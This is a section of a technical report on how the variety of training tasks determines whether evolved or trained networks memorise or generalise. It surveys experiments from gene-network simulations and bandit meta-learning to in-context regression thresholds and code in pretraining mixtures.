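In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) combined varied targets with a penalty on connections. They simulated a network of genes that control one another's activity and together build an insect-like body. The body has four parts, such as the front wings and the tail, and each part has two useful forms. The team defined a class of eight target bodies, each a different combination of these forms, but exposed the network to only three. They then started the evolved network from random gene activity many times to see which bodies it tended to build.

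The targets took turns, and the length of each turn made a large difference.

| Generations before the target changed | What the evolved network built |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body that matched none of the targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new combinations |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | Only the first target |

No rate of change produced all eight bodies. At moderate rates, the network first became better at building both the targets it had encountered and those it had not. It then kept improving on the targets it had encountered while getting worse at the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. It happens when a network learns accidental features of its examples, such as a match between two body parts that appears in all three targets although nothing in the wider class connects them.

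The team then subtracted a penalty for connections:

fitness = match to the current target − λ × average strength of the connections

The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. With this change, the network built all eight bodies, including the five it had never encountered. Connections within a body part helped with every target, so their benefit outweighed the penalty. Connections between parts reflected coincidences and helped much less, so selection removed them. Penalizing the square of each connection's strength, a method engineers often use to train neural networks and call weight decay, weakens connections without removing them. It helped only slightly, as did random noise in the targets.

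In this experiment on evolved development, variety was necessary but not sufficient. The network generalised fully only when its examples shared independent parts and selection also favoured simplicity. The researchers gave it a good chance of success, because they penalised connections and a problem with independent parts requires few of them. They also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the unseen targets, which natural selection cannot do. The result held over a range of strengths, but the network learned nothing when the penalty was too strong.

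Kouvaris and colleagues argue that evolution and machine learning follow the same principles here, which supports premise 3, that gradient descent responds to variety as natural selection does. However, a language model's task can change with every example, because the model can often tell from its input which task it faces. The simulated organism gets no signal of which target currently applies and has to evolve towards it, so rapid switching produces a compromise. The organism's generality also belongs to its lineage, because its descendants can reach a new body form quickly but no individual learns anything.

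### When a network learns and when it does not

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied when it is better to learn within a lifetime than to rely on a fixed response, a question Stephens had asked about animals. Their networks played a game with two levers. One lever always gave a reward of 0. The other gave an average reward of μ, which stayed the same throughout a lifetime of *T* pulls but differed between lifetimes.

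The researchers drew μ from a bell curve centred on −1. The curve's spread, σₚ, sets how much μ differs between lifetimes, which they call ecological uncertainty. The result of each pull varied randomly around μ with a spread of σₗ. This noise makes μ harder to discover, so they used it to represent task complexity.

Reinforcement learning changed the networks' weights so that actions that had led to reward became more likely. The weights stayed fixed within a lifetime, so a network could adapt only by using its memory of earlier pulls and rewards. In this respect it resembles a language model learning in context.

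The best strategy is to try the uncertain lever *n* times and then stay with whichever lever seems better. Its expected total is

−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × *V*

Each trial loses 1 on average, and *V* is the average gain per later pull from knowing the result. Suppose first that there is no noise, so one trial reveals μ exactly. If σₚ = 1, the uncertain lever is better in 16% of lifetimes and *V* is about 0.083, so a trial is worthwhile only if the lifetime is longer than about 13 pulls. If σₚ = 2, four pulls are enough. If σₚ = 0.5, the uncertain lever is so rarely better that the lifetime must be about 237 pulls long.

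Noise can make learning pointless even when lifetimes differ a lot. With σₚ = 1, σₗ = 10 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, ten trials lose 10 units on average, and they provide so little information that using it gains less than 0.01 units over the other 90 pulls.

The best network therefore either explores and then chooses, or always takes the safe lever, with a sharp boundary between the two regimes. A fixed response can be best for the familiar reason that the environment hardly varies. It can also be best when the right choice varies a great deal and matters, if learning it would take too much of the lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour should include what is too complex to learn in time, as well as what always works.

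The trained networks followed this theory closely across a grid of conditions, and the boundary between learning and a fixed response moved as predicted when lifetimes became longer. Near the boundary, where the two are about equally good, the same varied training can produce either one, depending on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, in conditions where learning was slightly better. Some never touched the uncertain lever, while others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

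A second experiment used a six-by-six maze. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of 5 places, and a large one in any of 11. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the start and could go back for more. Agents with short training lifetimes always walked to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. The mazes were equally varied in every case, so only the length of a lifetime determined whether the network learned a fixed route or a way of searching. Agents also did worse when tested with a lifetime much longer or shorter than the one they had trained on.

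These results extend the fruit-fly experiments, in which learning evolved only where experience was reliable enough. They also count against a simple form of the argument about networks, because more variety favours learning only if an agent has enough evidence and enough time left to use it.

### From generated game levels to generated worlds

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier recommended that tasks for artificial agents stay partly similar as they change, so that inborn behaviour is still useful. Several well-known projects in reinforcement learning had this form. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels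 but badly on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

This is good evidence that variety can stop a network from memorising, because the researchers changed only the number of levels. But each agent trained on only one game, and all the levels of a game have the same rules. The agents learned to play that game in general, as the logic circuits had learned one family of goals.

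In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a neural network to control a robot hand using automatic domain randomisation. Training began in a single simulated world. Whenever the network did well enough, the program widened the range of some physical property, such as cube size or finger friction. The aim was for the real world to seem like one more variation. The physical hand then turned a real cube, but it managed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

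When the researchers erased the network's memory during a trial, it slowed down and then recovered, which suggests that it had been learning about the particular cube and hand. They explained this with the storage argument from the start of the report, applied to simulated worlds instead of sums. Lange and Sprekeler's findings add the condition that agents must adapt quickly enough for it to be useful before the trial ends.

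DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team varied the goals as well as the surroundings. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The final agents had trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could make progress in games absent from training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, often by moving objects around until something worked. XLand contains far more variety than the circuit experiments, but its new games also combined familiar parts, since all the games used the same physics and objects and the same small vocabulary for describing goals.

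### Language-model agents

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, which begin reinforcement learning after training on a large part of the internet. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments that generate problems, check the answers by program and adjust the difficulty to the model's current ability. Training on more of these environments consistently improved reasoning on problems outside them. Training on all 400 raised a small model's average score on six separate reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing.

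That comparison makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gain. It does not separate the effect of the number of environments from the effects of their quality and adjustable difficulty, although the experiments with smaller collections suggest that the number matters. Each problem also has a single answer to check, whereas an agent usually has to take many steps and respond to what happens.

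*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a test with longer tasks. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments with their own tools and data, for tasks such as planning a trip under several constraints. Reinforcement learning in these environments improved the model's scores on separate tests of tool use. A version that had practised only coding and web search did not improve on those tests. The narrower training also contained a very large number of examples, so the useful variety was in the kind of task. But the generated environments may have helped because they resembled the tests more closely, with tools to call and constraints to satisfy.

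*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents trained in one kind of environment were tested in others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents more in a simulated science laboratory than training on realistic household tasks did. This is some evidence that obvious resemblance between environments is not what matters for transfer. Agents transferred better from environments that gave them more information to process and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions also helped, much as noise in the targets had slightly helped the simulated insects.

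Sokoban and a laboratory look very different, but both require an agent to plan several steps ahead and avoid actions it cannot undo. Environments may therefore share structure that a list of their subjects would not reveal. The shared structure may also come from the model itself, because it has already learned about boxes, laboratories and plans in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may mostly improve its use of that knowledge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train networks from scratch on equal numbers of related and unrelated environments, as Parter and colleagues did with their circuits.

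## How task diversity replaces memorising with a general rule

A small network trained from scratch on invented tasks has no earlier knowledge that could confound the result. Researchers know every task it was trained on, and they can raise the number of tasks while keeping the number of examples fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, and much of the later work builds on it. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions.

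### Two solutions to the same task

Each task is a linear rule with eight hidden coefficients, *w*. The rule multiplies each of the eight numbers in an input *x* by its coefficient, sums the results and adds random noise to give the output *y*. A sequence contains 16 inputs and their outputs, all from one task, and the network predicts each output from the pairs before it. The network's own weights stay fixed during testing, so any adjustment to the task is in-context learning.

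Before training, the team drew *M* tasks, each a set of coefficients, from a bell curve. Every training sequence used one of these *M* tasks with new inputs and new noise, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences. The tests used either the same *M* tasks or new ones from the same bell curve.

If the task is certain to be one of the *M*, the best method is to weigh them against the evidence. This is the memorising solution:

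estimate of *w* = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*w*ₘ

*p*ᵢ = e^(−*E*ᵢ ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all *M* tasks)

*E*ᵢ is task *i*'s total squared error on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits these pairs better gets a larger share *p*ᵢ, and the shares add up to one. Statisticians call this a Bayesian average over the known tasks.

For new tasks from the bell curve, the best method is ridge regression, which is the generalising solution here:

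estimate of *w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

*X* is a table with one row for each input so far, *y* is the list of outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The σ²*I* term keeps the estimate near zero until there is enough evidence to move it. Without that term, this would be ordinary least squares. The formula doesn't use the *M* tasks, so it works as well on new tasks as on old ones.

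A case with one input number shows the difference. Suppose training contained only two tasks, with coefficients +1 and −1. The memorising solution reduces to tanh(Σ*xy* ÷ σ²), an S-shaped function that always lies between −1 and +1. Ridge regression reduces to Σ*xy* ÷ (Σ*x*² + σ²). Let every input be 1 and the noise variance be 0.25, as in the experiment, and suppose the noise is zero in these examples. The table gives both estimates for a new task with coefficient 0.5 and for the known task with coefficient +1.

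| Examples so far | New task (0.5): memorising | New task (0.5): ridge | Known task (1): memorising | Known task (1): ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The new coefficient is closer to +1 than to −1, so with more examples the memorising solution converges to +1, which is wrong, while ridge regression converges to the correct value, 0.5. On the known task, however, the memorising solution is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression is still 20% too low. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore memorise, because the general rule is not the best solution to the tasks in the training data.

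### The diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of training tasks, *M*. With up to about 64 tasks, its errors closely matched those of the memorising solution, so it did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to do better than the memorising solution on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

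That change was gradual, but a sharper one appeared when the team trained the network on more sequences from each task. Up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training favoured memorising, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it moved the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks and even though this left its training loss higher than necessary. At 32,768 tasks, the network had received about 3,900 sequences from each one, so it had ample opportunity to learn them individually.

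The memorising solution also improves as tasks accumulate. With a thousand known coefficients scattered along a line, one would probably lie close to 0.5, but eight dimensions leave much more empty space between the known tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it did as badly there as the memorising solution. With 1,024, it did better than the memorising solution but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression, while the memorising solution still failed. The network also beat a blurred version of the memorising solution, in which each stored task covers a small region instead of a point, so imprecise memory alone does not explain its success on new tasks.

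The threshold varied with the network and the task. For a smaller, four-layer network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, an eighth of the main network's figure. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. When the inputs had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. It therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space would grow exponentially.

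A learner can become more general with little loss of performance on its training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner trained on 24 to 192 tasks, with the total number of training prompts fixed. Adding tasks made a kernel learner, which uses fixed features of the input, more accurate on new tasks but less accurate on the training tasks. A feature learner, which can change its features during training, mainly gained accuracy on new tasks.

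### Limited capacity and the penalty for complexity

The simplest explanation of the threshold is the storage argument from the start of the report, that a network with limited room cannot hold a separate answer for every task. This fits the results for the small network, which had a lower threshold, and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold. But widening the main network had no effect. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), wider networks did switch at a higher diversity, though even the widest, 16 times as wide as the narrowest, still switched.

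The same work points to a confound. If the total number of examples is fixed, doubling the number of tasks halves the data for each. When the researchers added tasks but kept the data per task constant, the network kept retrieving stored tasks. They conclude that the switch is caused by the shrinking data per task, not by the number of tasks itself. This is hard to reconcile with the regression experiment, where quadrupling the data per task did not move the threshold. The experiments used different tasks, and a fourfold increase may have been too small to show the effect. Until this is resolved, experiments that fix the total number of examples are a less clean test of diversity than they seem.

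Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the training data and how complicated it is. They express the network's preference as the logarithm of the odds of memorising over generalising:

log-odds = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*C*

*N* is the number of training steps and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the penalty for its extra complexity,

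Δ*C* = ln 2 × (*K*ₘₑₘ^β − *K*ₑₙ^β)

where *K*ₘₑₘ and *K*ₑₙ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising solutions. The team estimated each one by compressing the solution's code and data as far as possible and measuring the result. A file for the memorising solution has to list all *M* tasks, so it grows as tasks are added, while a file for ridge regression stays the same size. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

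Early in training *N* is small, so the penalty dominates and the network prefers the simpler, general solution. As training continues, the evidence for the memorising solution accumulates. At log-odds of −3 the predicted behaviour is about 5% memorising and 95% generalising, at 0 it is an even mixture, and at +3 the proportions are reversed. The switch happens when the log-odds reach zero, after

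*N*\* = (Δ*C* ÷ γΔ*L*)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

steps. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple this time. More tasks also reduce Δ*L*, because the two solutions come to make similar predictions. If Δ*L* halved as well, the time would be 16 times as long.

With only three fitted constants for each setting, the formula very closely predicted the networks' outputs in linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. It also worked for training conditions left out of the fitting. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and so memorised more. If that holds generally, enlarging a network without broadening its data should make it less general, at least in how it handles tasks like those in training.

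The formula allows a fixed threshold only if the two solutions become practically indistinguishable. At any lower diversity, memorising should eventually take over. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, which they say disagrees with the regression experiment. Raventós and colleagues had extended some of their small networks' training to 2 million steps and found no such drift above the threshold. The drift may be too slow to appear in that time, or the formula may describe the urns better than the regression tasks.

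Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between a compressed file's size and the difficulty of implementing the same solution in a transformer, and they acknowledge that this assumption is a crucial limitation. The formula also explains little about how a network develops a bias toward the simpler solution, because it predicts outputs without reference to the weights.

### A race between circuits

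In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose a mechanism for this transition that does not depend on the network having limited capacity to memorise. Their network received 100 items, each with a label of +1 or −1, followed by a repeat of one item without its label. It could predict the missing label by recalling it from training or by finding the earlier copy of the item and using the label beside it. Only the second method works for items not seen in training.

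Different parts of the one-layer transformer carry out these methods. An attention head, which compares items in the input and passes information between them, can find the copy. A feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time, can memorise labels. The transformer memorised when training contained far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it contained far more. A lack of capacity was not what stopped it memorising, because the feed-forward network memorised quickly in separate tests with between 500 and 50,000 items.

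Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between memorising and learning to copy. Both reduce the same loss, so once one has removed most of the error, the gradient that would improve the other becomes very small. A larger training set doesn't make finding a copy harder, but it does make memorising slower. The time needed to memorise *M* items grows roughly as *M*^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The threshold is the number of items at which memorising becomes slower than learning to copy.

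Unlike a simple capacity limit, this account predicts that the threshold rises with sequence length. Longer sequences slow the attention head's learning in proportion to their length, so the threshold should rise as the length to the power 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the length raises the threshold about 2.7-fold, even though the network's capacity is unchanged.

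The race also explains why networks near the threshold rarely end up between the two outcomes. With 9,666 items, about 250 runs with different random starting weights either learned to copy fairly soon or never did. Lange and Sprekeler found a similar division among their lever-pulling networks.

Learning to copy also depended on chance imbalances between the labels in a sequence. If a sequence contains more +1 labels than −1 labels, the repeated item is slightly more likely to have the label +1. This weak clue pushes the attention head in the direction that eventually lets it copy. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence equal numbers of both labels, the threshold rose greatly and many networks never learned the general method. Gradient descent can therefore find the general solution on one training set but miss it on another with the same number of tasks.

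### An exact transition in linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, simplified the network until they could calculate the transition. Linear attention keeps the comparisons between inputs but leaves out the feed-forward network and some other parts of a transformer. The team returned to linear regression and subtracted the error on training tasks from the error on new tasks. When the sequences are very long and the training data very plentiful, this gap becomes

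(1 − *M*/*D*) × (1 + *c*ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)) if *M* is less than *D*

0 if *M* is greater than *D*

*D* is the number of input dimensions, ρ is the variance of the noise, and *c* depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the sequences. Without noise, the gap is 1 − *M*/*D*. With 100 dimensions, it is 0.75 for 25 tasks, 0.5 for 50 tasks and zero above 100, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1.

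Geometry may explain why the change comes at one task per dimension. In 100 dimensions, 50 sets of coefficients can point in at most 50 independent directions, so a network trained on them learns nothing about the other 50. Linear attention also can't store a list of separate tasks. It fits about *D*² numbers to all the tasks together, and once the tasks cover every direction, those numbers also work for new tasks.

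The result explains only part of what happens in a full transformer. The thresholds Raventós and colleagues found also grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, but they were about 2,000 tasks per dimension, not one. Unlike linear attention, a network with feed-forward layers can store individual tasks instead of learning the general rule. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some steps in their derivation are not rigorous, but their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

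### Generalisation that fades

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that a transformer could learn to solve tasks in context and then gradually lose the ability as training continued. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same loss in a middle range of task diversity. Their results suggest that a race and a capacity limit both matter, but at different thresholds.

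The sequences used an alphabet of ten symbols, and each was generated by one of *M* Markov chains, which are tables of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network could memorise the *M* tables, work out which one had produced the sequence, and predict from its probabilities. Or it could generalise by counting how often each symbol had followed another in the sequence so far. If the symbol 3 had appeared eight times and 7 had followed it six times, then after another 3 the network could give 7 a probability of about 75%. Counting works for any table but needs a longer sequence than memorising does to become accurate.

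At first, every network used only the overall frequency of each symbol. What happened next depended on the number of chains.

| Number of chains | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorised the chains and never learned to count pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned to count pairs and later switched to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | It should count pairs indefinitely |

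The lower threshold comes from a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy described. Slowing only the counting circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold. Slowing one circuit does not change how much a network can store, so capacity cannot explain the doubling.

The upper threshold seems to be a capacity limit. The closer the number of chains came to 7,000, the longer the network kept counting before it began to memorise, and halving the remaining distance roughly quadrupled the extra time. Because no training run can last forever, Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this trend to find the point where the time becomes infinite. A separate extrapolation, from the fraction of chains that the network memorised, gave about 5,000. Both figures suggest a real limit, but it is still only a prediction that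 generalisation lasts above it.

They also traced the two circuits. The counting circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that Anthropic's researchers had earlier found in language models. The first layer marks each symbol with the symbol before it. The second finds the positions where that mark matches the current symbol and copies the symbols there. The memorising circuit averages evidence from the whole sequence into a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies the chain. A later layer converts this vector into the stored probabilities. When the team replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted according to the second chain's table.

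This experiment provides the kind of internal evidence that premise 4 requires, and it shows that memorising and generalising can be separate mechanisms. But a circuit that memorises can also learn to generalise. In a stripped-down network with no induction head, the task-vector circuit did so when the vector was large enough and the chains were diverse enough. The vector could then carry the probabilities themselves, so the later layer no longer had to look them up.

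The cause of fading may depend on how researchers train the network. Gibson and colleagues regard it as a form of overfitting, because memorising eventually gives a lower training loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, copying faded only when weight decay acted more strongly on the copying part than on the memorising part. Without this stronger decay, the copying part kept strengthening, but more and more slowly. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a related pattern in which test loss rises during training when there are few tasks but falls steadily when there are many. Kouvaris and colleagues' evolved gene networks also generalised before they began to overfit, so this sequence also occurs outside transformers.

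Fading means that a single test at the end of training can be misleading, because a network trained on the same data can generalise after a million steps but memorise after ten million.

### Which kind of diversity helps

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues identified two properties of a training set, other than the number of tasks, that encouraged in-context learning in a simple classification task that Nguyen and Reddy later adapted. One was burstiness, meaning that an item tends to occur several times close together, as a character's name does in one chapter of a novel. This makes it useful to consult the recent input. The other was a large number of rare classes, which makes it difficult to memorise an answer.

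Natural data often have many rare items because frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 10,000 items, the 100 most common would account for about 53% of all occurrences and the least common 9,000 for about 24%. A network that had memorised the common items would still make many errors on the rest. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, these errors keep the gradient from disappearing, so the general method still has time to develop.

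The structure that tasks share also matters. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks are drawn from, such as lines or planes within the space of all possible tasks. The network first learns the structure common to the tasks, then learns their differences much faster. With this kind of diversity, it can generalise to tasks that could not have appeared in training. Like Parter and colleagues' circuits, it benefits from varied tasks that share a structure.

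*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear-attention theory to test tasks that come from a different distribution than the training tasks, and to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. A simplified version of its measure of mismatch divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, then averages the ratios.

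Suppose tasks have two coefficients, and in training the first has a variance of 1.8 and the second only 0.2. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the mismatch is 1. If their total variance of 2 is all in the first coefficient, the mismatch is (2 ÷ 1.8 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.56. If it is all in the second, the mismatch is (0 + 2 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 2, or 5. The number and overall size of the tasks are the same in each case, but in the last case the test tasks vary only in the coefficient that barely varied in training.

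The full measure also accounts for noise, sequence length and the limited number of training tasks. For a two-layer transformer, it ranked the test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simplified version reached 0.96, and a standard measure of general similarity only 0.39. The theory was developed for linear attention, a much simpler network, so this is good evidence that alignment matters in other networks too, at least for regression.

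In the theory, increasing diversity by adding training tasks can raise the error on test tasks when the training distribution is poorly aligned with the test distribution. One plausible reason is that more tasks let the network learn the training distribution more exactly, including which directions it can safely ignore there.

When there are few training tasks, a network can do better if they concentrate more heavily on the main directions of the test distribution than the test tasks do. The network then learns a few directions well instead of spreading its limited evidence across all of them. Letey and colleagues found that this advantage weakened as the number of training tasks grew, and that too much concentration increased the error. A broad mixture is therefore a better choice when there are enough tasks to cover it.

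### What small models leave untested

In these experiments, each general rule covers only one family of problems. Ridge regression can fit any set of eight coefficients, but it assumes a linear relation, and an induction head that counts pairs cannot do regression. The experiments show how a network generalises from its training tasks to new tasks in the same family, but they do not test whether a network trained on many families would develop one mechanism for all of them or a separate rule for each.

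The thresholds also cannot be converted directly into amounts of text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. We therefore cannot use the figure of 16,384 regression tasks to judge whether web-scale data are above or below the corresponding threshold for language. Nguyen and Reddy add that larger models may contain many interacting circuits, and that natural tasks may have no clear line between memorising and generalising. Completing a half-remembered proverb, for example, involves some of both.

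Differences in size make it even harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Larger networks can store more tasks, so they need more diverse tasks to learn a general rule instead of memorising, but their builders usually give them more varied data as well. The small-model results show that these two changes have opposite effects, but not which effect is stronger when both happen together.

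These networks received their tasks in random order throughout training. Training a transformer on one group of tasks for a long time before switching to another would match Potts's long phases more closely. None of the threshold experiments tested whether such a transformer would forget the earlier group, as Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks did, or learn each new group faster than the last.

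## What breadth of data does in large language models

A language model trains on many families of problems at once, unlike the small networks trained on invented tasks. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made the original case that varied text alone can teach many tasks, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Most language systems of the time learned a single task from human-labelled examples. GPT-2 instead trained only to predict the next token in WebText, a collection of millions of web pages.

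Some web pages happen to contain a task together with its answer. A travel writer might quote a French proverb and then give it in English, and a network that predicts the English words well has in effect translated the French. Other pages end with a summary after the letters "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Nobody labels these passages as translation or summarisation, but a network lowers its loss by learning from them.

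Given a document and questions about it, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a reading test called CoQA. This matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, although GPT-2 had not used the test's 127,000 or more training examples. The result shows that training on broad text can be enough to teach a task. It doesn't show that breadth was the reason, because Radford and colleagues compared networks of different sizes that had all trained on the same data, WebText. To test breadth, researchers have to vary the data instead, and they need a way to measure how varied the data are.

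### Measuring breadth

Lee, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, proposed a measure called the Task2Vec diversity coefficient. They take a batch of text from a dataset and retrain the last layer of GPT-2 on it. They then estimate how strongly a small change in each weight of the network would alter its predictions for that batch. The resulting list of numbers, *f*, is a kind of fingerprint of the batch. The coefficient is the average distance between the fingerprints of two batches drawn at random:

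diversity = average of (1 − *f*₁·*f*₂ ÷ (|*f*₁| × |*f*₂|))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two fingerprints, so the distance depends only on their proportions. With two weights, the distance between the fingerprints (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and the distance between (3, 1) and (6, 2) is zero.

| Data | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Almost always the same token | 0.05 |
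| Background sections of US patents | 0.16 |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 0.17 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.21 |
| C4, a set of filtered web pages | 0.24 |
| The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 0.40 |

The coefficient ranks real text sensibly, with specialised collections at the bottom and web pages near the top. But random tokens score far higher than any real text, and a network can learn nothing from them except that they are random. A high coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the data contain many tasks.

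The coefficient also depends on how the researchers group the text. Five parts of the Pile had a combined coefficient of 0.29 when each batch came from a single part, but only 0.22 when batches mixed the parts, because mixed batches resemble one another. This is similar to Levins's distinction between coarse-grained and fine-grained environments, since the same text counts as more varied when the differences fall between batches rather than within them.

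Text can vary in at least three ways: topic, format and procedure. Word problems about trains, wages and recipes vary in topic, but they share one procedure if every answer comes from multiplying two numbers. Restating one of the problems as a table, a conversation and a line of code varies the format. Adding problems that require sorting a list or finding a contradiction varies the procedure. Lee and colleagues found that their coefficient rose with both the number of hidden topics in artificial text and the size of its vocabulary, so it does not separate these kinds of variety.

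Variety in topics, formats and procedures bears differently on the argument about general-purpose mechanisms. New topics can add facts to store without requiring a new method. New formats favour a network that can recognise the same content in different forms. Only varied procedures can test whether a network uses shared mechanisms for many kinds of problem, which the regression experiments left open.

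### Adding code to the mixture

Computer code differs from ordinary prose in all three respects. Developers had long suspected that training on code improves models at tasks unrelated to programming, but the models they compared usually differed in other ways too. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained their own networks, each with 374 million weights, on mixtures of web text and code, using five random seeds for each mixture.

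In one set of runs, the researchers kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. This kept the amount of training equal, but runs with more code had less English. In the other set, they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added as many as 132 billion tokens of code. They fitted a straight line to the scores on each test. The table gives the changes those lines predict, in percentage points, as code rises from none to half of the data.

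| Test | Total data fixed | Text fixed, code added |
|---|---|---|
| Translating new sentence structures into logical notation | +7 | +8 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6 | +20 |
| General knowledge | −4 | −5 |
| Finding the shared meaning of a word part | −5 | −2 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −21 | −13 |

The first test measures compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. During fine-tuning, a phrase such as "on the mat" describes only the object of a sentence, and in the test it describes the subject. Petty and colleagues found little overall improvement in whether the brackets in the answers balanced, so code seems to have helped the networks work out who did what to whom, rather than just write well-formed notation. More data of the same kind did not have this effect. With 264 billion tokens, the fitted lines give about 24% accuracy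 for a half-code mixture and 15% for text alone.

The losses are harder to interpret. Where code replaced text, the networks had seen less English. That can't explain the losses where the amount of text stayed fixed, though code may have competed with English for the network's capacity. But networks that received extra text instead of code also got worse at forming passives as training grew longer. The two fitted lines for that test should start at the same score, because the training data are identical when there is no code, but they start at 78% and 91%, so the slopes are only rough estimates.

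Petty and colleagues also examined the wider BigBench collection of 204 tasks, excluding those about programming. On the multiple-choice tasks, with total data fixed, more code made the effects vary more across tasks and increased the gains on the tasks that benefited most. The average effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.10). If a second kind of data made a network more general, most tasks should have improved. At this network size, at least, the mixture helped some tasks and hurt others, as the usual trade-off between specialists and generalists would suggest. Larger networks have more capacity for both kinds of data, so combining them may do less harm.

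### The same fact in many contexts

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) invented a language small enough to control completely, so that they could isolate variety of format. A "fact" is a pair of tokens that belong together, as "France" and "Paris" do. A "template" is a random process that generates the surrounding tokens and sets where the pair goes. They used 100 facts and 10 templates, and varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often in all conditions, so only the number of fact-template combinations changed.

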